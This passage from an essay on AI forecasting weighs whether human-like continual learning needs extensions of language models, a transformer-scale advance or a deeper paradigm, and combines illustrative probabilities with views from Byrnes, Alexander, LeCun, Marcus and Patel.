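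Byrnes calls his point narrow. It doesn't cover a system whose software keeps collecting experience and updating the model's parameters, because such a system learns from the updates and not from imitation. He doubts that this would get far with language models, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that notes will be enough, but only a weak reason to doubt that retraining will be. The Continual-ARC results split the same way, since notes helped models with familiar rules and only retraining clearly helped with new ones.

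The case for extending present methods therefore depends mostly on retraining. Retraining already gives small models some lasting gains, and scale should reduce forgetting. But none of these experiments shows a model learning a job from a few corrections without engineers designing its training.

### Where a new method would branch off

People who think language models will fall short often say that AI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander asks how new it would have to be. He pictures the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, and all descendants of the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, chatbots included, share a very distant one. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. On that view, even a new paradigm would keep most of what the field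 has built.

Alexander takes LeCun to believe that the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models. LeCun's recent statements fit this. In a lecture at Brown University, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He wants systems to learn from images, video and other noisy data until they can predict the results of an action, which would let them plan. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he says language models are close to useless with video or industrial sensors, and that this is why there are still no domestic robots.

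In a paper that deals more directly with learning, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose one system that learns from observation, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them in response to signals it generates itself. Today, engineers make the third system's kind of decision when they choose training data. If the proposal worked, it would supply much of the self-direction that current models lack. It is hard to say whether it would be an advance on the scale of the transformer or a deeper one, since it could keep neural networks and still change how they learn.

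Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and calls such hybrids the most promising path to systems that both recognize patterns and reason reliably. In *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (Antithesis, 2026), he says that pure language models will not reach AGI and cites Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as a product that already uses symbolic methods.

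Marcus's main complaint is about reasoning and trust, but a hybrid that reasoned perfectly might still forget the biologist's corrections overnight. LeCun's example of robots is closer to the question of human-like learning, because a child learns to clear a table from little experience. Both men believe that language models are missing something important, which is some evidence that extensions won't be enough. But they have believed this for years, even as language models did things LeCun had said they never would. Since they recommend different replacements, their agreement about the problem is weak evidence of how hard the solution will be to find.

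### How quickly laboratories could switch

Alexander also argues that needing a new paradigm might cause almost no delay. In his view, while larger language models keep getting better, laboratories don't need an alternative and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stalled, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which they would try the proposals they already had. One would work, and progress would resume where it had stopped. He concludes that the best forecast comes from extrapolating the progress of language models, even if those models never reach AGI themselves.

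The companies would have a head start. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes, who expects a much deeper change than Alexander does, says that the five years from the first language models to GPT-4 included time to build huge data centres and train many experts. The next paradigm will not have to wait for either. The companies would also have proposals to choose from. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several researchers making similar bets.

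But a quick switch requires one of those proposals to be right. If Byrnes is correct that none of the dozens of theories of the cortex explains how it learns, laboratories could try every existing idea in a few months without finding one that works. Alexander's argument therefore supports a short delay if one transformer-sized advance is enough, especially if someone has already published it, but gives much less support if the field needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

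Companies may also never get a signal to switch. Patel observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. A company could keep reporting better models every few months while lasting learning hardly improved. Its managers would not see progress stall and would have little reason to move their computing power to something else. Alexander's extrapolation has the same problem, because nobody has a long record of progress in lasting learning to extrapolate from.

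### Whether AI will speed up the search

Any estimate of the time remaining could be much too long if AI makes research faster. Suppose human-like learning has a 2% chance of arriving each year at the present pace. Over ten years that comes to

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

If research ran three times as fast, those ten years would contain thirty years' worth of it, and the chance would be

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

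Patel doubts that automated researchers could discover a way of learning that they lack themselves. The commenter who answered him thinks they only have to speed up ordinary research, not make the discovery alone. In the scenario *AI 2027*, as the comment describes it, companies at first just update their models more often, every month and then every week. Later, with much of the research automated, they find a more principled method that is closer to how people learn. The commenter expects something similar, though later than in the scenario.

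Compressing the final 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3, as the comment suggests, is a fivefold speed-up. If the speed-up begins in five years, human-like learning arrives six to eight years from now. Five ordinary years followed by five at this speed also contain thirty years' worth of research. With a 2% chance per year's worth of research, the ten-year chance is again 45%.

Automating programming alone would not make research five times as fast. If programming takes up half the time of a research project and AI reduces that half to nothing, the project still takes half as long as before. For a fivefold speedup, AI would have to remove 80% of the time, including much of what researchers spend waiting for experiments and deciding which ones to run.

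Patel suggests, less convincingly, that a researcher must have an ability in order to discover it. Evolution produced human learning by trial and error, though it took an extremely long time. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* offers a more relevant comparison. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but language models have recently appeared to produce new insights anyway. However, mathematics may be unusually favourable to them, since a proof can be checked without an experiment, whereas testing whether a new learning method retains what it learns takes weeks.

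Company leaders expect much more. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two. If he is right about research, Patel's objection will soon look very weak. But he heads a company that sells such models, and his predictions don't measure how much faster anyone's research has become.

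Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as other tools have. He compares them to Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he also questions the popular belief that language models have gone through a long series of efficiency improvements. To the extent that they have, he thinks the improvements depend on the models' heavy use of data and computation, which a brain-like system would not share. An AI that was very good at finding more such improvements could speed up progress in language models but still contribute little to finding a different method.

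In a forecast of human-like learning, the assumption that research will double in speed is easier to defend than the assumption that it will become three or five times as fast, because a doubling could come mostly from faster programming. Doubling the speed would raise the ten-year chance in the example from 18% to 33%. Tripling it only from the sixth year onwards would have a similar effect.

### Combining the routes

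A forecaster can now combine her estimates. For each description of what is needed, she multiplies the probability that it is correct by the chance of human-like learning within ten years if it is, and then adds up the results:

P(arrival) = Σ P(route) × P(arrival | route)

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The two sets of weights represent the views of two forecasters who agree on how long each kind of work would take but disagree about which kind is necessary.

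| What is needed | Chance within ten years | Hopeful forecaster's weight | Doubtful forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions of present methods | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| One advance on the scale of the transformer | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Something deeper | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Combined chance within ten years | | 48.5% | 32% |

The doubtful forecaster thinks language models will probably need to be replaced by something fundamentally different, and gives that replacement only a 15% chance of arriving in time. Her overall estimate is still 32%. Half of that comes from the possibility that a single large advance will be enough, and a quarter from the possibility that she is wrong about present methods.

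The weights should come from evidence about what current systems lack, including the measurements of the gap, the experiments with notes and retraining, Byrnes's argument about imitation and any early signs of lasting learning. The chances should come from evidence about how fast people find and develop new methods. The 50% is close to what Alexander's nine-year wait for another transformer implies. The 15% reflects the long record of failure, the small number of independent attempts and how recently a human lifetime's worth of computation became cheap.

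It is easy to count the same fact twice, once in the weights and again in the chances. Suppose a model fails the ten-laboratory trial next year, and the hopeful forecaster responds by adopting the doubtful forecaster's weights. Her estimate falls from 48.5% to 32%. If she then decides that the same failure should also make her more pessimistic about the timing, and cuts the three chances to 50%, 30% and 10%, her estimate falls again, to 20%.

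A fact can legitimately affect both numbers if it provides separate evidence about each. To check, she can assume that extensions of present methods will be enough and ask what the failed trial would then show about timing. If the model had narrowly failed on retention but passed everything else, the trial might show very little about timing. The laboratories' spending on ready-made skills needs the same check, because it could suggest either that extensions are not working or that they will take a long time.

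Faster research would raise the chance of success on each route. If research ran three times as fast on every route, the 80%, 50% and 15% would become 99%, 88% and 39%, assuming each route has a constant chance of success per year of research. The hopeful forecaster's total would rise to 76% and the doubtful one's to 59%. A forecaster who doubts present methods but expects a large speed-up should therefore be more confident than one who has hopes for present methods but expects no speed-up. This makes the pace of research at least as important to the forecast as the dispute about language models, which gets far more attention. The calculation would overstate the effect if the original chances already allowed for some help from AI.

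### What the published forecasts are forecasts of

Published forecasts can serve as a check on these totals if they concern the same event. Patel's is the closest match. He wrote in December 2025 that human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years, which puts it between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. He attached no probability, but his whole range falls within the next ten years, so he seems more optimistic than the hopeful forecaster. His forecast of a "decade or two" for AGI is longer because his definition of AGI requires automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

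Byrnes's June 2025 forecast for the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years". He expects that paradigm to be brain-like AGI and to lead to superintelligence within about two years of looking relevant. If "probably" means 80%, spread evenly over that range, and the other 20% is split equally between earlier and later dates, the chance by the end of 2036 is roughly 36%, close to the doubtful forecaster's 32%. Byrnes's figure for human-like learning alone could be higher, because he might be wrong about language models and because a machine could learn a job as people do without being superintelligent.

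Simanaitis (2025), in *RETHINKING A.I. PART 2*, quotes Marcus as predicting that by the end of the decade neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling". This prediction is about methods, and it could come true even if no machine learned a job from a few corrections. Amodei's prediction about software developers could also come true that way, if models did the work with skills from their training.

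The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2017 gave dates for a harder target than learning an office job. They also answered before language models could hold a conversation, so their dates are a poor guide to what specialists expect now. Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is not directly comparable either, because it leaves out how close existing systems seem to be, and the weights in the table depend on that evidence.
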